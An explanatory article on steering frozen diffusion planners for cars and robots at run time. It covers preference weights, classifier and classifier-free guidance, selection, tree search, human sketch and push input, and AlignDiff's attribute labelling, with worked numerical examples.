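# Inference-time preference alignment for planning agents: adjusting safety, efficiency and cost without retraining

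## Trajectory planners, competing objectives and run-time preferences

A self-driving car takes the same passenger along the same route on two mornings. On Monday the passenger is late and wants to arrive fast. On Tuesday there is time to spare, and the passenger would rather save energy. Li, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *TORA*, open with an example of this kind. Inference-time preference alignment is a family of methods for such cases: a person states a wish at the moment the agent plans, and the agent plans differently although its network stays exactly as training left it. ("Inference" is the machine-learning word for running a model after training.)

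Designers usually train such an agent with reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores behaviour and training increases the expected total reward. If they combine speed and energy use into one reward, they fix the trade-off between the two before deployment. Trial and error on public roads is also dangerous, so most work on these planners uses offline training on a fixed dataset of recorded trips.

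### How a diffusion planner makes a plan

Diffusion models are best known as image generators. They turn random noise into a picture by removing a little of the noise at a time. A diffusion planner does the same with a trajectory: the sequence of states (the car's position, speed, battery charge) and actions (steering, throttle) over the next stretch of road. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, built Diffuser, which Ubukata, Li and Tei (2024), in *Diffusion Model for Planning*, a review of 41 papers, list as the first planner of this type. Decision Diffuser followed later in 2022, from Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*

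Training starts by spoiling recorded trips. Take a trajectory τ_0, laid out as an array with one column per moment, and mix in noise:

τ_k = √ᾱ_k · τ_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_k) · ε

Here ε is an array of Gaussian random numbers of the same shape, and k counts noising steps from 1 to K. The factor ᾱ_k falls from nearly one to nearly zero, so at step K almost nothing of the trip remains. (The letter k has nothing to do with time on the road, for which the usual letter is t.) A network called the noise predictor, ε_θ, receives the spoiled trajectory and the step number and estimates the noise. Training adjusts its parameters θ to minimise

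L(θ) = E ‖ε − ε_θ(τ_k, k)‖²

averaged over trips, steps and draws of noise. No reward appears in this loss. The network learns which trips are plausible given the data, good or bad. A planner that has had this training on the whole dataset, before anyone applies a preference, is the reference planner.

Planning runs the process backwards:

1. Observe the current state and fill an empty plan with random noise.
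2. Estimate the noise, remove part of it, add a little fresh randomness, and repeat until the step count reaches zero.
3. After every denoising step, overwrite the first column with the car's real state, so that the plan begins where the car is. Image editors fill in a missing patch of a photograph in the same way, which is why the technique has the name inpainting.
4. Execute the first action, observe what happened, and plan again.

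Diffuser generates all timesteps of a plan together. Janner and colleagues chose this design because a sensible next move depends on the plan's destination, which a model that generates the plan in order has not yet reached. Each denoising step only makes neighbouring timesteps consistent with each other, but repeating the step many times makes the whole plan consistent. In one demonstration, they trained Diffuser only on straight paths, and it generated a V-shaped path by joining two of them where they crossed.

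In Decision Diffuser, Ajay and colleagues changed how the planner gets its actions by denoising only states. Actions are harder to model because they are often discrete, and sequences of joint torques change less smoothly than positions do. A separate network, the inverse dynamics model, is trained on the same recorded data to predict the action that leads from one state to the next: a_t = f_φ(s_t, s_{t+1}).

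Janner and colleagues used mazes to test how much such a planner, Diffuser, can change its behaviour at run time. With a fixed goal, Diffuser averaged 119.5 on a scale where 100 stands for a reference expert. When they moved the goal at the start of every run without retraining the network, it averaged 129.4. The strongest of the older learning methods fell from 47.0 to 16.9, even after they had adapted it to moving goals. On ordinary simulated locomotion with one fixed reward, Diffuser averaged 77.5 and two older methods averaged 77.6 and 78.9, so its advantage was in flexibility and long mazes rather than in performance everywhere. The maze tests changed a destination, which is much simpler to specify than a trade-off between speed and energy, and no person was involved in specifying it.

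Diffusion planning is slow because every plan needs many passes through the network. Janner and colleagues sped it up by adding some noise to the previous plan and denoising that, instead of starting from scratch. On one walking task, this let them use a tenth of the denoising steps with little loss of performance.

### The noise predictor and the score

In this field a score is not a mark out of ten. It is the gradient of the log-probability of a trajectory: the direction in which a small change to the plan would make it more plausible fastest. Write σ_k = √(1 − ᾱ_k) for the size of the noise. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, give the exact relation, which for a perfectly trained noise predictor is

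∇ log p(τ_k) = − ε_θ(τ_k, k) / σ_k

The minus sign appears because the noise points away from the data and the score points back toward it. Ajay et al. and Li et al. both omit the sign and write the score as proportional to the predicted noise. This is harmless as long as the sampler subtracts the predicted noise, but the sign matters once a preference is included, because adding a term to the score means subtracting it from the predicted noise.

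### Several objectives at once

With m objectives, a trajectory earns a list of rewards, R_1(τ) to R_m(τ), instead of a single number. Preference weights w_1 to w_m are non-negative, sum to one, and turn the list back into a number:

R_w(τ) = w_1·R_1(τ) + … + w_m·R_m(τ)

Suppose the car can choose among four plans, with invented rewards between 0 and 10. The late passenger gives speed a weight of 0.8 and energy a weight of 0.2, and the relaxed passenger does the reverse.

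| Plan | Speed | Energy saving | R_w, late | R_w, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 3.4 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.2 |

The late passenger gets A and the relaxed one gets C. Equal preference weights select B, which scores 6.0 against 5.5 for A and C. Nobody gets D, because B is better on both objectives. A, B and C make up the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse.

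Weighted sums can miss part of the front. If B scored only 5 on each objective, it would still be on the front, because no other plan would beat it on both. But with equal weights, A and C would each score 5.5 to B's 5, and any other weights would favour one of them even more. No choice of weights would then select B, even for a passenger who wanted a balanced ride.

Researchers usually measure a front by its hypervolume, the size of the region between a fixed reference point and the front. With the reference point at (0, 0), the front above covers 18 + 24 + 6 = 48 units of area. Without B it covers 32, and D adds nothing. Hypervolume alone does not show whether the solutions leave large gaps, so *PD-MORL* (2022) also reports sparsity, the average squared distance between neighbouring solutions on the front. Lower sparsity is better. The front above has a sparsity of 25, or 98 without B.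 *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (Zhu, Dang and Grover, 2023) reports the same two measures for its benchmark D4MORL, a collection of recorded simulated motion in which objectives such as speed and energy use compete. The preferences in D4MORL are drawn from probability distributions that the researchers chose.

Neither measure shows whether each passenger got the right plan. A faulty planner that gave C to the late passenger and A to the relaxed one would still have a hypervolume of 48. *C-MORL* (2024) also reports expected utility, the weighted return averaged over a set of test preferences. This measure does reveal the fault, because over the three preferences used above it is 7.07 for a correct planner and 4.27 for the faulty one.

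### The target most methods share

A planner that chased R_w alone would be dangerous. It could settle on a plan that looks excellent only because the reward function is wrong about it, or one that the car cannot drive. Most methods therefore look for a distribution over trajectories, p, that earns a high weighted reward and stays near the reference planner p_ref:

maximise E[R_w(τ)] − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

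KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and it is zero when they coincide. The solution has a short form:

p*(τ) ∝ p_ref(τ) · exp(R_w(τ)/β)

To see why, let Z be the constant that makes p* sum to one. The quantity to maximise then equals β·log Z − β·KL(p ‖ p*). Only the divergence depends on p, and it reaches its minimum of zero when p = p*.

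The number β sets the price of leaving the reference planner. Say the recorded trips lead it to choose A 20% of the time, B 60% and C 20%, and the passenger is late. With β = 10 hardly anything changes: A rises to 24% and B stays near 61%. With β = 1, A takes 62% and B 37%. At β = 0.1 the car picks A practically every time. Lai and colleagues describe the same pattern in general terms: a small β buys reward at the expense of diversity, and raises the risk that the model exploits flaws in the reward. (They also write exp(βr) in one chapter, where a large β does what a small one does here, so a reader who compares papers has to check the convention.)

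The formula multiplies probabilities that the reference planner already assigns, so a plan with zero probability stays at zero, however strongly the passenger wants it.

In Diffuser, Janner and colleagues also multiply the reference distribution by a function h(τ), which may encode a goal, a constraint or a reward. For rewards, they use the exponential of the total reward, which gives the formula above with β = 1 and a single objective.

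### Two forms of guidance

Knowing the target is not the same as sampling from it. Guidance adds a term to each denoising step that pushes the trajectory towards some property c, for instance "uses little energy". Bayes' rule splits the score that one would like to have into two parts:

∇ log p(τ_k | c) = ∇ log p(τ_k) + ∇ log p(c | τ_k)

The reference planner supplies the first part. In classifier guidance a second network, trained on noisy trajectories, estimates how likely the property is and so supplies the other. In terms of predicted noise this gives

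ε̂ = ε_θ(τ_k, k) − ω · σ_k · ∇ log p_φ(c | τ_k)

The guidance scale ω sets how strongly sampling favors the desired property. When ω is 1, sampling follows the true conditional distribution. Above 1, the plans show the property more strongly and usually vary less. To favor high-reward plans, Janner and colleagues replace the classifier with a network that predicts a trajectory's return, and shift the mean of every denoising step along that network's gradient.

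Classifier-free guidance does without the second network. A single noise predictor sees the property as an extra input during training, except that training hides the property at random, typically one time in ten, behind a blank value ∅. The planner can then make both a conditioned and an unconditioned prediction, and the sampler extrapolates from one to the other:

ε̂ = ε_θ(τ_k, ∅, k) + ω · (ε_θ(τ_k, c, k) − ε_θ(τ_k, ∅, k))

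With ω = 0 the planner ignores the property, with ω = 1 it uses the conditioned prediction unchanged, and above 1 it exaggerates the difference between the conditioned and unconditioned predictions. Some papers, such as *AlignDiff* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), instead multiply the conditioned prediction by 1 + w and the unconditioned one by −w, so their w = 0 corresponds to ω = 1 here.

Ajay and colleagues prefer the classifier-free form because predicting the return of a noisy plan requires estimating a value function, the unstable part of reinforcement learning they wanted to avoid. They condition the planner on a return normalised to between 0 and 1, and set it to 1 at run time. They also show that conditions can be combined. In their example, each recorded path is labelled as ending either inside a large circle or outside a small circle with the same centre. When given both conditions,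 the planner produced paths that ended in the ring between the circles.

To steer a planner toward the shared target p*, we can replace the classifier with exp(R_w(τ)/β), which makes the guidance term the gradient of R_w divided by β. The resulting samples do not exactly follow p*, however. The reward function is defined on finished plans, whereas guidance has to act on noisy ones. Lai and colleagues prove that adding the gradient of such a term at every step does not, in general, produce samples from the tilted distribution, even with perfect scores and perfect numerical integration. A guided planner therefore only approximates the plans that the preference calls for, and we need experiments to measure how closely.

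### Preferences from pairwise choices

All of this presumes a reward function, and for some qualities of a ride nobody can write one. People find it easier to compare two rides than to give either a number. The Bradley–Terry model turns such comparisons into a plan rating u(τ):

P(τ_1 preferred to τ_2) = exp u(τ_1) / (exp u(τ_1) + exp u(τ_2))

The probability that one option is chosen over another depends only on the difference between their ratings. Equal ratings give an even chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts u until these probabilities match the recorded choices. Those choices may come from people who watched two videos, or from a program that totalled the reward for each option and marked the larger. Both kinds of choice go into the same formula, so a paper that reports learning "from preferences" may have used no human judgments.

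Direct preference optimization (DPO), first developed for language models, fine-tunes the planner on such pairs without a separate plan rating. It rearranges the formula for p* so that β·log(p_θ(τ)/p_ref(τ)) serves as the rating, and raises this quantity for the preferred trajectory relative to the rejected one. Because a diffusion model's exact probabilities take a lot of computation, the version for diffusion models uses a bound built from single denoising steps.

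### What a person can state at run time

The value that carries the wish into the planner is the preference setting. It takes several forms, shown here for the energy-saving morning.

| Form | What the passenger supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preference weights | The importance of each objective | Speed 0.2, energy 0.8 |
| Attribute levels | How strongly the ride should show a trait, from 0 to 1 | Speed 0.3 |
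| Target return | The total reward that the plan should reach | 0.9 of the best on record |
| Cost limit | A ceiling | At most 3 kWh |
| Risk level | The share of worst cases that counts | Average use over the worst 10% of trips |
| Request in words | A sentence | "No rush today" |

The average over a worst share of cases is known as conditional value at risk, or CVaR.

These forms differ in how easily users can state them and testers can check them. Anyone with a meter can check a limit of 3 kWh. Preference weights of 0.2 and 0.8 don't specify an outcome, so a test must first establish which plan is best under them, and the answer changes with the units used for energy. Li and colleagues doubt that users can give exact trade-offs, because their preferences are often vague and change with the situation. Attribute levels are closer to how people talk, but users also need a way to show that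 they don't care about an attribute, since a speed of 0 means the slowest ride available. Dong and colleagues therefore send a mask with the levels, a row of ones and zeros that marks which attributes the person cares about. Their language interface compares a typed request with a stored list of instructions and sets the levels to those of the closest match.

"Without retraining" means only that nothing is trained when preferences change at run time. A good deal of training may have come before. Guidance towards a reward may require a network that predicts returns from noisy plans, and classifier-free guidance requires training data labelled with the property to be controlled. Another approach trains a whole planner for each objective and mixes the planners at run time. If a passenger asks for something new, such as a comfortable ride, the work required depends on the method. A planner that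 takes speed and energy as inputs has no input for comfort and needs further training. An approach with one planner per objective needs a new planner trained for comfort, but the others can stay as they are. A planner that follows the gradient of a reward needs a formula or a network that rates comfort, but its own parameters do not change.

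## Guiding a frozen planner with a rating of its plans

Suppose a passenger wants a slow ride, but the reference planner is already trained and has no input for "slow". Someone has to add a plan rating u(τ) from outside, either a formula, such as the negative of the average speed, or a separately trained network. With the planner's weights frozen, the sampler can follow the rating's gradient while it denoises, use the rating to choose among finished plans, or do both in a search.

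### Following the gradient

Gradient guidance is classifier guidance with the gradient of the rating, ∇u(τ_k), in place of the gradient of the classifier's log-probability. The rating therefore has to be differentiable, and it has to mean something for a plan that is still mostly noise. A network trained on noisy trajectories, like the one in Diffuser, meets the second condition. Solving the noising formula for the finished plan avoids such training:

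τ̂_0 = (τ_k − σ_k · ε_θ(τ_k, k)) / √ᾱ_k

The sampler rates this estimate and carries the gradient back through the noise predictor to τ_k.

According to *VG-Steer* (2026), recent methods for robots share this mechanism and differ mainly in the signal they feed into it, which ranges from a person's direct input to a learned model of an action's outcome.

### How far guidance can move a plan

Reduce a plan to one number, its speed v in metres per second. In the recorded trips, v follows a normal distribution with mean 10 and variance 4, so the standard deviation is 2. The passenger wants to go slower, and the rating is −λv. With β = 1, the shared target is

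p*(v) ∝ exp(−(v − 10)²/8) · exp(−λv)

Completing the square gives another normal distribution, with the same variance and a mean of 10 − 4λ. At λ = 0.5 the mean is 8, one standard deviation below the reference mean, where there are many recorded trips. At λ = 2 the mean is 2, four standard deviations below the reference mean, and the reference planner would produce a plan that slow only about once in 32,000 attempts. At λ = 3 the mean is −2, a negative speed, which means the car would be driving in reverse.

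The rating doesn't stop this, because a linear rating has the same gradient at every speed. Only the reference planner restrains the plan, and it does so least reliably where data are scarce. A dataset of 10,000 trips would probably contain none at 2 m/s, so the noise predictor has to extrapolate there. In *DynaGuide*, Du and Song (2025) describe how a strong gradient pulls the half-finished plan away from the network's training data, so that the network mispredicts the noise and the errors compound over the remaining steps. The resulting motion can be jerky or incoherent.

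The same example shows why guidance misses its target even when λ is small. For a noisy speed v_k, the exact correction to the score is

−λ · 4√ᾱ_k / (4ᾱ_k + σ_k²)

The simplest form of guidance adds −λ at every step, which is correct only at the very end. Near the start, at ᾱ_k = 0.01, the correct push is −0.39λ, so the plan gets more than twice that. At ᾱ_k = 0.25, the correct push is −1.14λ, so the plan gets slightly too little. Rating the estimate τ̂_0 instead gives exactly the correct push here, but only because the rating is linear and the speeds are normally distributed.

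### Drawing many plans and keeping the best

Selection does not change the denoising. The planner draws N plans, the rating scores each finished plan, and the agent executes the highest-rated one. Selection needs no gradient, so the rating can be any program that returns a number, including one that averages only a plan's worst outcomes (its CVaR). Every candidate is a plan the reference planner would have made without the rating, so the chosen plan should be about as drivable as the rest. AlignDiff, by Dong and colleagues, uses selection as a last step, after a planner that already takes the preference as an input.

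The drawback is that a batch of sampled plans may not include the kind of plan you want. In the speed example, the slowest of 5 plans averages 7.7 m/s, a little below the target mean for guidance with λ = 0.5. The slowest of 50 averages 5.5 m/s, and the slowest of 1,000 averages 3.5 m/s. Small batches also tend to miss rare choices. If one plan in a hundred takes the coast road, a batch of 5 includes it 5% of the time and a batch of 50 about 40%. Du and Song give this as a reason to prefer gradients, along with the computation needed to run the policy many times for each decision.

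On ordinary benchmarks, though, selection does very well. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, trained and evaluated more than 6,000 diffusion models. For selection, they drew 50 plans by default and chose one using a critic, a network that predicts total future reward. For both forms of guidance, they tuned the strength on each task, and for classifier-free guidance they also tuned the target return. The table gives each method's best average over several planning strides, where a stride is the number of real timesteps between two planned states.

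| Task | Selection | Classifier guidance | Classifier-free guidance | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D, a point in a maze | 163.6 | 127.3 | 93.5 | 58.8 |
| AntMaze, a legged robot in a maze | 83.2 | 71.3 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| Kitchen, a robot arm | 83.8 | 62.3 | 88.6 | 64.5 |

On a further set of robotic-hand tasks, selection averaged 69.5, classifier-free guidance 67.7 and classifier guidance 62.0. Lu and colleagues suggest that selection does best when the data contain many near-optimal trajectories. The two maze datasets contain many of these. Most of the kitchen data are mediocre, and classifier-free guidance did best on the kitchen tasks.

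That explanation needs amending when people's preferences differ. Selection then depends on how often the reference planner produces the kind of plan a particular passenger wants, and a dataset full of expert trips can contain hardly any slow ones. Lu and colleagues optimised one fixed reward per task, so they had no reason to vary how often the planner produced the preferred kind of plan.

### When the rating is wrong

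In the detailed AntMaze results, selection surprisingly did worse than using unselected plans. At a stride of 5, selection averaged 29.6, compared with 41.4 for unselected plans and 41.5 for classifier guidance. At a stride of 1, selection again came last of the three. If the critic had ranked the 50 candidates even roughly by how they would turn out, the top-rated plan could hardly have done worse than a random one. The critic probably rated bad plans higher than good ones, although repeated replanning may have played some part.

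Some of this happens with any imperfect rating. Suppose each rating is the plan's true quality plus an independent error, both with a standard deviation of 1. The top-rated of 50 plans then looks 3.2 points better than average, but half of that is luck, because choosing the highest rating also favours plans with large positive errors. If a few plans have enormous errors, drawing more candidates makes it more likely that one of them is chosen.

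Gradient guidance carries a further risk because it changes the plan in whichever direction raises the rating, whereas selection can exploit only the rating's errors on plans the planner itself produced. Guidance may therefore produce combinations that appear in no recorded trip, where a learned rating is as untested as the noise predictor.

A hand-written formula can mislead a planner too. In *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner*, Jeon, Min and Park (2025) use a maze task in which the path has to touch a piece of gold on its way to the exit. The accurate rating is minus the smallest distance between the path and the gold. For guidance, they replace it with minus the sum of the distances at all moments. This provides a gradient everywhere, but it also pulls parts of the path towards the gold when they should be heading for the exit. They return to the accurate rating to choose among finished plans,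 which is sensible because that choice needs no gradient.

### Searching over partly denoised plans

Gradient guidance also fails when the rating has several peaks, because it tends to climb the nearest or widest one. To show this, Jeon and colleagues built a task in which a robot arm places four blocks. The rating has a wide peak around a mediocre location, where a block earns half a point, and a narrow peak around a better one, where it earns a full point.

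Their planner combines guidance with selection. It needs no further training, and works as follows:

1. Differentiate the rating with respect to each entry of the state. Entries with a gradient, here the block positions, can follow the rating. The others, such as the joint angles, cannot.
2. Denoise a batch of "parent" plans from pure noise. Add a repulsive force between the entries that the rating ignores, so that the parents spread out. The designer can also apply ordinary guidance to the rest.
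3. Pick a random moment in each parent and keep the plan up to that point. Add some noise to the remainder, a tenth of the full number of steps in the arm tasks, and denoise it again with guidance. This yields a "child".
4. Rate all the parents and children, and execute the best.

The third step matters because a lightly noised parent still resembles the recorded data, so the guided denoising starts where the noise predictor is reliable. Jeon and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified case in which the recorded plans lie in a flat subspace and the rating is the sum of a narrow peak inside the subspace and a broad one outside it. Guided sampling from pure noise ends up near the broad peak, at plans unlike the data, but it reaches the narrow peak if it starts from a plan that was generated without guidance and then lightly noised.

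In the two-peak task, plain gradient guidance averaged 31.1, selection 35.7 and the tree search 66.8. In the maze with one piece of gold to find, they averaged 6.8, 21.1 and 43.7, with selection given twice as many initial plans to offset the child plans that the tree search generates. The tree search gained less over selection on simpler arm tasks, scoring 36.9 against 31.4 for placing blocks at given targets and 61.2 against 59.9 for stacking them. It took 8 to 16% longer than selection on the arm tasks. On a four-goal AntMaze task, the tree search scored 73.8 for goals found against 56.5 for selection when both used 64 plans, but with 256 plans the scores were 69.5 and 69.3. When the reference planner sometimes produces good plans on its own, selecting from a large enough batch seems to work about as well as the tree search.

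Jeon and colleagues' results suggest that the children matter more than the spreading of the parents, although they call the spreading their key advantage over earlier methods. Removing the children lowered the two-peak result from 66.8 to 35.5, while removing the repulsive force lowered it only to 66.6. The method also remains sensitive to the strength of guidance, since doubling the default lowered the result from 67.1 to 64.0 in a separate run. The final choice depends on the rating, so a wider search will also find more of the rating's mistakes.

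### Pointing, sketching and pushing

So far a formula or a network has stood in for the person. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, let people state what they wanted by direct interaction with a frozen robot policy. A robot policy of this kind generates the next short stretch of motion rather than a whole trip, but it denoises in the same way. They tried three forms of input:

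- **A point.** The user clicks on a spot in the camera image, and depth data turn it into a location in space. The cost of a plan is its average distance from that location.
- **A sketch.** The user draws a path. The cost is the distance between plan and sketch, moment by moment, added up.
- **A physical correction.** The user takes hold of the arm and moves it. That motion overwrites the first part of the plan.

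They compared six ways of bringing such input into the plan. In the first experiment, a policy that had learned only collision-free motion through a maze received sketches that could run through walls. The distances below are from the sketch to the closest plan in a batch of 32 and to the average plan.

| Method | How the input enters | Closest | Average | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | It does not | 0.27 | 0.28 | 1% |
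| Output perturbation | Replace the start of the plan and let the policy continue from there | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2% |
| Post-hoc ranking | Draw a batch and keep the plan nearest to the input | 0.16 | 0.28 | 1% |
| Biased initialization | Start denoising from a noisy copy of the input | 0.11 | 0.14 | 6% |
| Guided diffusion | Follow the gradient at each step | 0.11 | 0.18 | 6% |
| Stochastic sampling | Follow the gradient several times at each noise level | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1% |

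Post-hoc ranking is another name for selection. It moved the best plan closer without adding collisions, but it depends on the plans being varied. When Wang and colleagues repeated the test with a transformer policy whose plans were all similar, ranking brought no improvement (0.26 before and after). Output perturbation raised that policy's collision rate from 16% to 35%.

Stochastic sampling is the new method in the comparison. It takes a guided denoising step, adds noise to return to the same level, and repeats this several times before moving to the next level (four times in the maze). The repetition lets the noise predictor bring the plan back towards the data each time guidance shifts it. According to Wang and colleagues, plain guidance roughly samples from the sum of the policy's distribution and the one defined by the user's input, so a plan can be sampled even if it is plausible only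 under the input's distribution. They say repeated passes come closer to sampling from the product, which requires a plan to be plausible under both. The shared target p* is a product of this kind.

Two more experiments used discrete choices. In a simulation, a user in virtual reality drew a sketch to indicate which block the robot should pick up next. In a toy kitchen, a policy trained on 120 demonstrations controlled a real arm, and the user tried to make it perform a different skill from the one it was about to perform. All figures are percentages of trials.

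| Method | Did what the user intended | Executed successfully | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, ranking | 33 | 100 | 33 |
| Blocks, guidance throughout | 86 | 15 | 15 |
| Blocks, guidance in early steps only | 83 | 84 | 67 |
| Kitchen, no steering | 38 | 90 | 34 |
| Kitchen, weak guidance | 37 | 82 | 32 |
| Kitchen, stochastic sampling | 71 | 73 | 55 |
| Kitchen, pushing the arm | 89 | 37 | 30 |

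Wang and colleagues interpret these results as a trade-off in which the robot fails more often the more closely it follows the user. By the first column alone, pushing the arm ranks first in the kitchen and guidance throughout ranks first with the blocks, but both rank last when success is also counted. Pushing moves the arm into positions that the demonstrations do not cover, which the policy handles badly.

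The trade-off depends on the method, though. With the blocks, switching guidance off for the later steps lowered alignment by 3 points and raised success by 69. The early steps set the plan's rough shape, including which block the arm approaches. The later ones fill in the detail, which the policy does better without guidance. In the kitchen, plain guidance did no better than no steering because Wang and colleagues had to keep it weak. A stronger gradient made the motion incoherent before it produced the intended skill. Stochastic sampling tolerated a setting twenty times as strong.

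Jeon and colleagues later tested adding stochastic sampling to selection and found little benefit. The combination averaged 19.3 in the single-gold maze, against 21.1 for selection alone, and 62.8 on AntMaze goals, against 61.3. Repeated sampling passes keep a plan near the data, which doesn't help much when the rating guides it toward the wrong local maximum.

The inputs in these experiments came from people, which is unusual in this literature. Wang and colleagues measured whether the robot did what the click or sketch indicated, but they did not study how well users can steer the robot, which they leave to later work.

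### Robot policies in 2025 and 2026

Later work on robots has mostly changed where the rating comes from. Du and Song steered by pictures of wanted and unwanted outcomes, such as an open drawer. They kept the policy frozen but trained a separate dynamics model to predict, from the current camera image and a noisy sequence of actions, what the scene will look like much later. The rating rises as the predicted scene approaches any of the wanted pictures and falls as it approaches an unwanted one, and its gradient flows through the dynamics model into the actions. They also adopted the repeated passes of Wang and colleagues, which allowed stronger guidance. In a simulated room with drawers, switches and buttons, the robot performed the target behaviour in 70% of trials on average, 8.7 times as often as without steering. The wanted pictures were the last frames of recorded demonstrations, so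 this tested steering towards a known outcome, not towards a wish a person had expressed.

*RoboPrompt* (2026) turns sparse human input into a rough draft of the motion, which the frozen policy then refines. Adjusting the step at which denoising starts changes how much the result follows the person's draft and how much it follows the policy's learned behavior. Selecting among candidate motions also remains popular. In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026), a vision-language model draws the desired path once, at the start, and a geometric check picks the best of five candidate motions fifteen times a second. *Towards Deploying VLA without Fine-Tuning* (2025) argues that selection works only if the policy can already generate a good action, so it refines the candidates towards an inferred goal instead of only choosing among them.

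All of these methods need a single rating, so a person with several preferences must first combine them. Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, argue that a weighted sum is unsuitable when one preference should always come first. Their delivery robot must not drive over a kerb that it can't climb, and within that limit its operator would like it to keep off the lawns. If a weighted sum deducts 100 points for the kerb and 1 for each metre of grass, the robot avoids the kerb on a short route but chooses it on a long one where the only alternative crosses 150 metres of grass.

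Jia and How rank the costs instead. Let g be the kerb cost and f the lawn cost. After a denoising step, the sampler moves the plan a small distance against the direction

d = ∇f + μ∇g, with μ = max(0, (φ − ∇f·∇g) / ‖∇g‖²)

φ is how much progress the method requires on the kerb cost, and it falls to zero when that cost does. Suppose φ = 0, ∇g = (1, 0) and ∇f = (−1, 1). Following the lawn cost alone would move the plan along (1, −1) and raise the kerb cost. Here μ = 1, so d = (0, 1) and the plan moves along (0, −1), which removes the part of the step that would have raised the kerb cost. The guarantee holds only for small steps, so selection applies the same ranking again. It keeps the candidates with nearly the lowest kerb cost, then those among them with nearly the lowest lawn cost, and finally compares those on progress towards the destination.

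In one example delivery, the frozen policy drove 28.3 metres on grass and the steered policy drove none. On a benchmark of 60 simulated deliveries, the paper reports substantially better compliance than tuned weighted sums achieved. On a manipulation benchmark where the sizes of the costs varied little between trials, a well-tuned fixed weight did equally well. In both benchmarks, a pair of cost formulas stood in for the operator.

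## Training one planner to take the preference as an input

Guidance with an outside rating works worst when the passenger wants something the reference planner seldom produces. A designer who knows in advance which qualities passengers will ask about can prepare for this during training. The designer labels each recorded trip, for example with "speed 0.3", and the noise predictor receives the label along with the noisy trajectory. At run time, the passenger's preference setting replaces the label. This is classifier-free guidance with the preference as the property c. The planner learns from the labels which trips are slow, though the data must still contain some slow trips.

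Dong and colleagues got the training labels for AlignDiff from people who compared recorded motions. For *MODULI*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used recordings of simulated robots that already included preference weights.

### From comparisons to attribute levels

AlignDiff controls three simulated robots, each with a fixed list of attributes. The one-legged hopper's attributes are speed and jump height. The two-legged walker's are speed, torso height, stride length, preference for the left or right leg, and "humanness", meaning how much its motion resembles a person's. The humanoid's are speed, head height and humanness.

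In the first stage, a hundred crowd workers watched pairs of three-second clips and marked, separately for each attribute, which clip showed more of it or whether the two were equal. They supplied 4,000 comparisons per robot. The workers weren't asked which motion they liked, so their answers can be reused for users with different preferences. For example, "the left one is faster" helps the planner whether a user wants fast or slow motion. When three of the workers later judged the same 100 pairs, all three agreed on 84% of pairs for speed and 72% for humanness.

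In the second stage, a transformer (a network that relates every moment of a sequence to every other) turns these answers into numbers. It reads a whole clip, since a single moment doesn't show a stride or a jump, and outputs one rating u_i for each attribute i. Training fits the Bradley–Terry model to each attribute separately, and an answer of "equal" counts as half a vote for each clip. The resulting ratings can take any value, so Dong and colleagues find the lowest and highest in the dataset and rescale:

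v_i = (u_i − min u_i) / (max u_i − min u_i)

Ratings of −3, 0 and 5 become strengths of 0, 0.375 and 1. A speed of 0.5 is therefore midway between the lowest and highest ratings, on a scale built from how reliably people could tell clips apart. It is not necessarily half the top speed or the speed of the median clip. A single outlier can shift the scale. If the highest rating were 13 instead of 5, the middle clip's strength would drop from 0.375 to 0.19.

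In the third stage, relabelling, Dong and colleagues cut all the recordings into pieces as long as a plan and ran the transformer on every piece. This meant 4,000 comparisons were enough to label 3.2 million recorded timesteps of the walker. On 800 comparisons held back from training, the transformer's predictions matched the workers' judgements about 92% of the time on speed, 88% on humanness and 83% on stride length.

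The last stage trains the planner on the relabelled pieces. Its noise predictor receives the strengths and the mask. AlignDiff divides each attribute into 100 levels and gives every level of every attribute its own learned vector. A speed of 0.3 selects vector 30, and a torso height of 0.3 selects vector 130. The mask multiplies these vectors, so an attribute the user leaves open contributes nothing, while a requested speed of 0 still contributes its vector. Multiplying the strengths directly by the mask would give 0 in both cases. When Dong and colleagues replaced AlignDiff's encoder with a plain network that used 0 for "don't care", their measure of how well the walker matched its settings fell from 0.621 to 0.544.

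The mask is set at random during training, so the planner learns from every combination of open and requested attributes. A mask of all zeros gives the unconditioned prediction.

### From attribute levels to a plan

Suppose a user asks the walker for a speed of 0.3 and leaves the other four attributes open. The sampler denoises a batch of plans in ten steps, with a guidance scale of 1.5 in AlignDiff's notation (ω = 2.5 in the notation used here). Dong and colleagues observed that with a smaller scale, the robot changed its behaviour more slowly but the plans stayed reliable. A larger scale sped up the change but sometimes produced plans the robot could not carry out.

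Exaggeration works better for a user who wants as much speed as possible than for one who wants a particular speed. Suppose the recorded speeds average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and plans conditioned on 0.3 average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If both distributions are normal, guidance's target distribution with ω = 2.5 has a mean of 0.295, close to the requested 0.3. If the planner has learned the label only loosely, and the conditioned plans have a standard deviation of 0.15, the mean drops to 0.24 and the robot walks more slowly than the user asked.

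A final selection step can correct some of this. The transformer from the second stage estimates the strengths v̂_i of each finished plan, and AlignDiff computes the squared distance to the target over the attributes that count:

J(τ) = Σ_i m_i · (v_i − v̂_i(τ))²

Here m_i is 1 for a requested attribute and 0 for an open one. The chosen plan should minimise J. Dong and colleagues write "maximise", but this must be a slip, because their pseudocode takes the minimum. With a target of 0.3, a plan at 0.35 has J = 0.0025 and a plan at 0.9 has J = 0.36, so maximising would pick the plan further from the target. Planning took 0.286 seconds per action.

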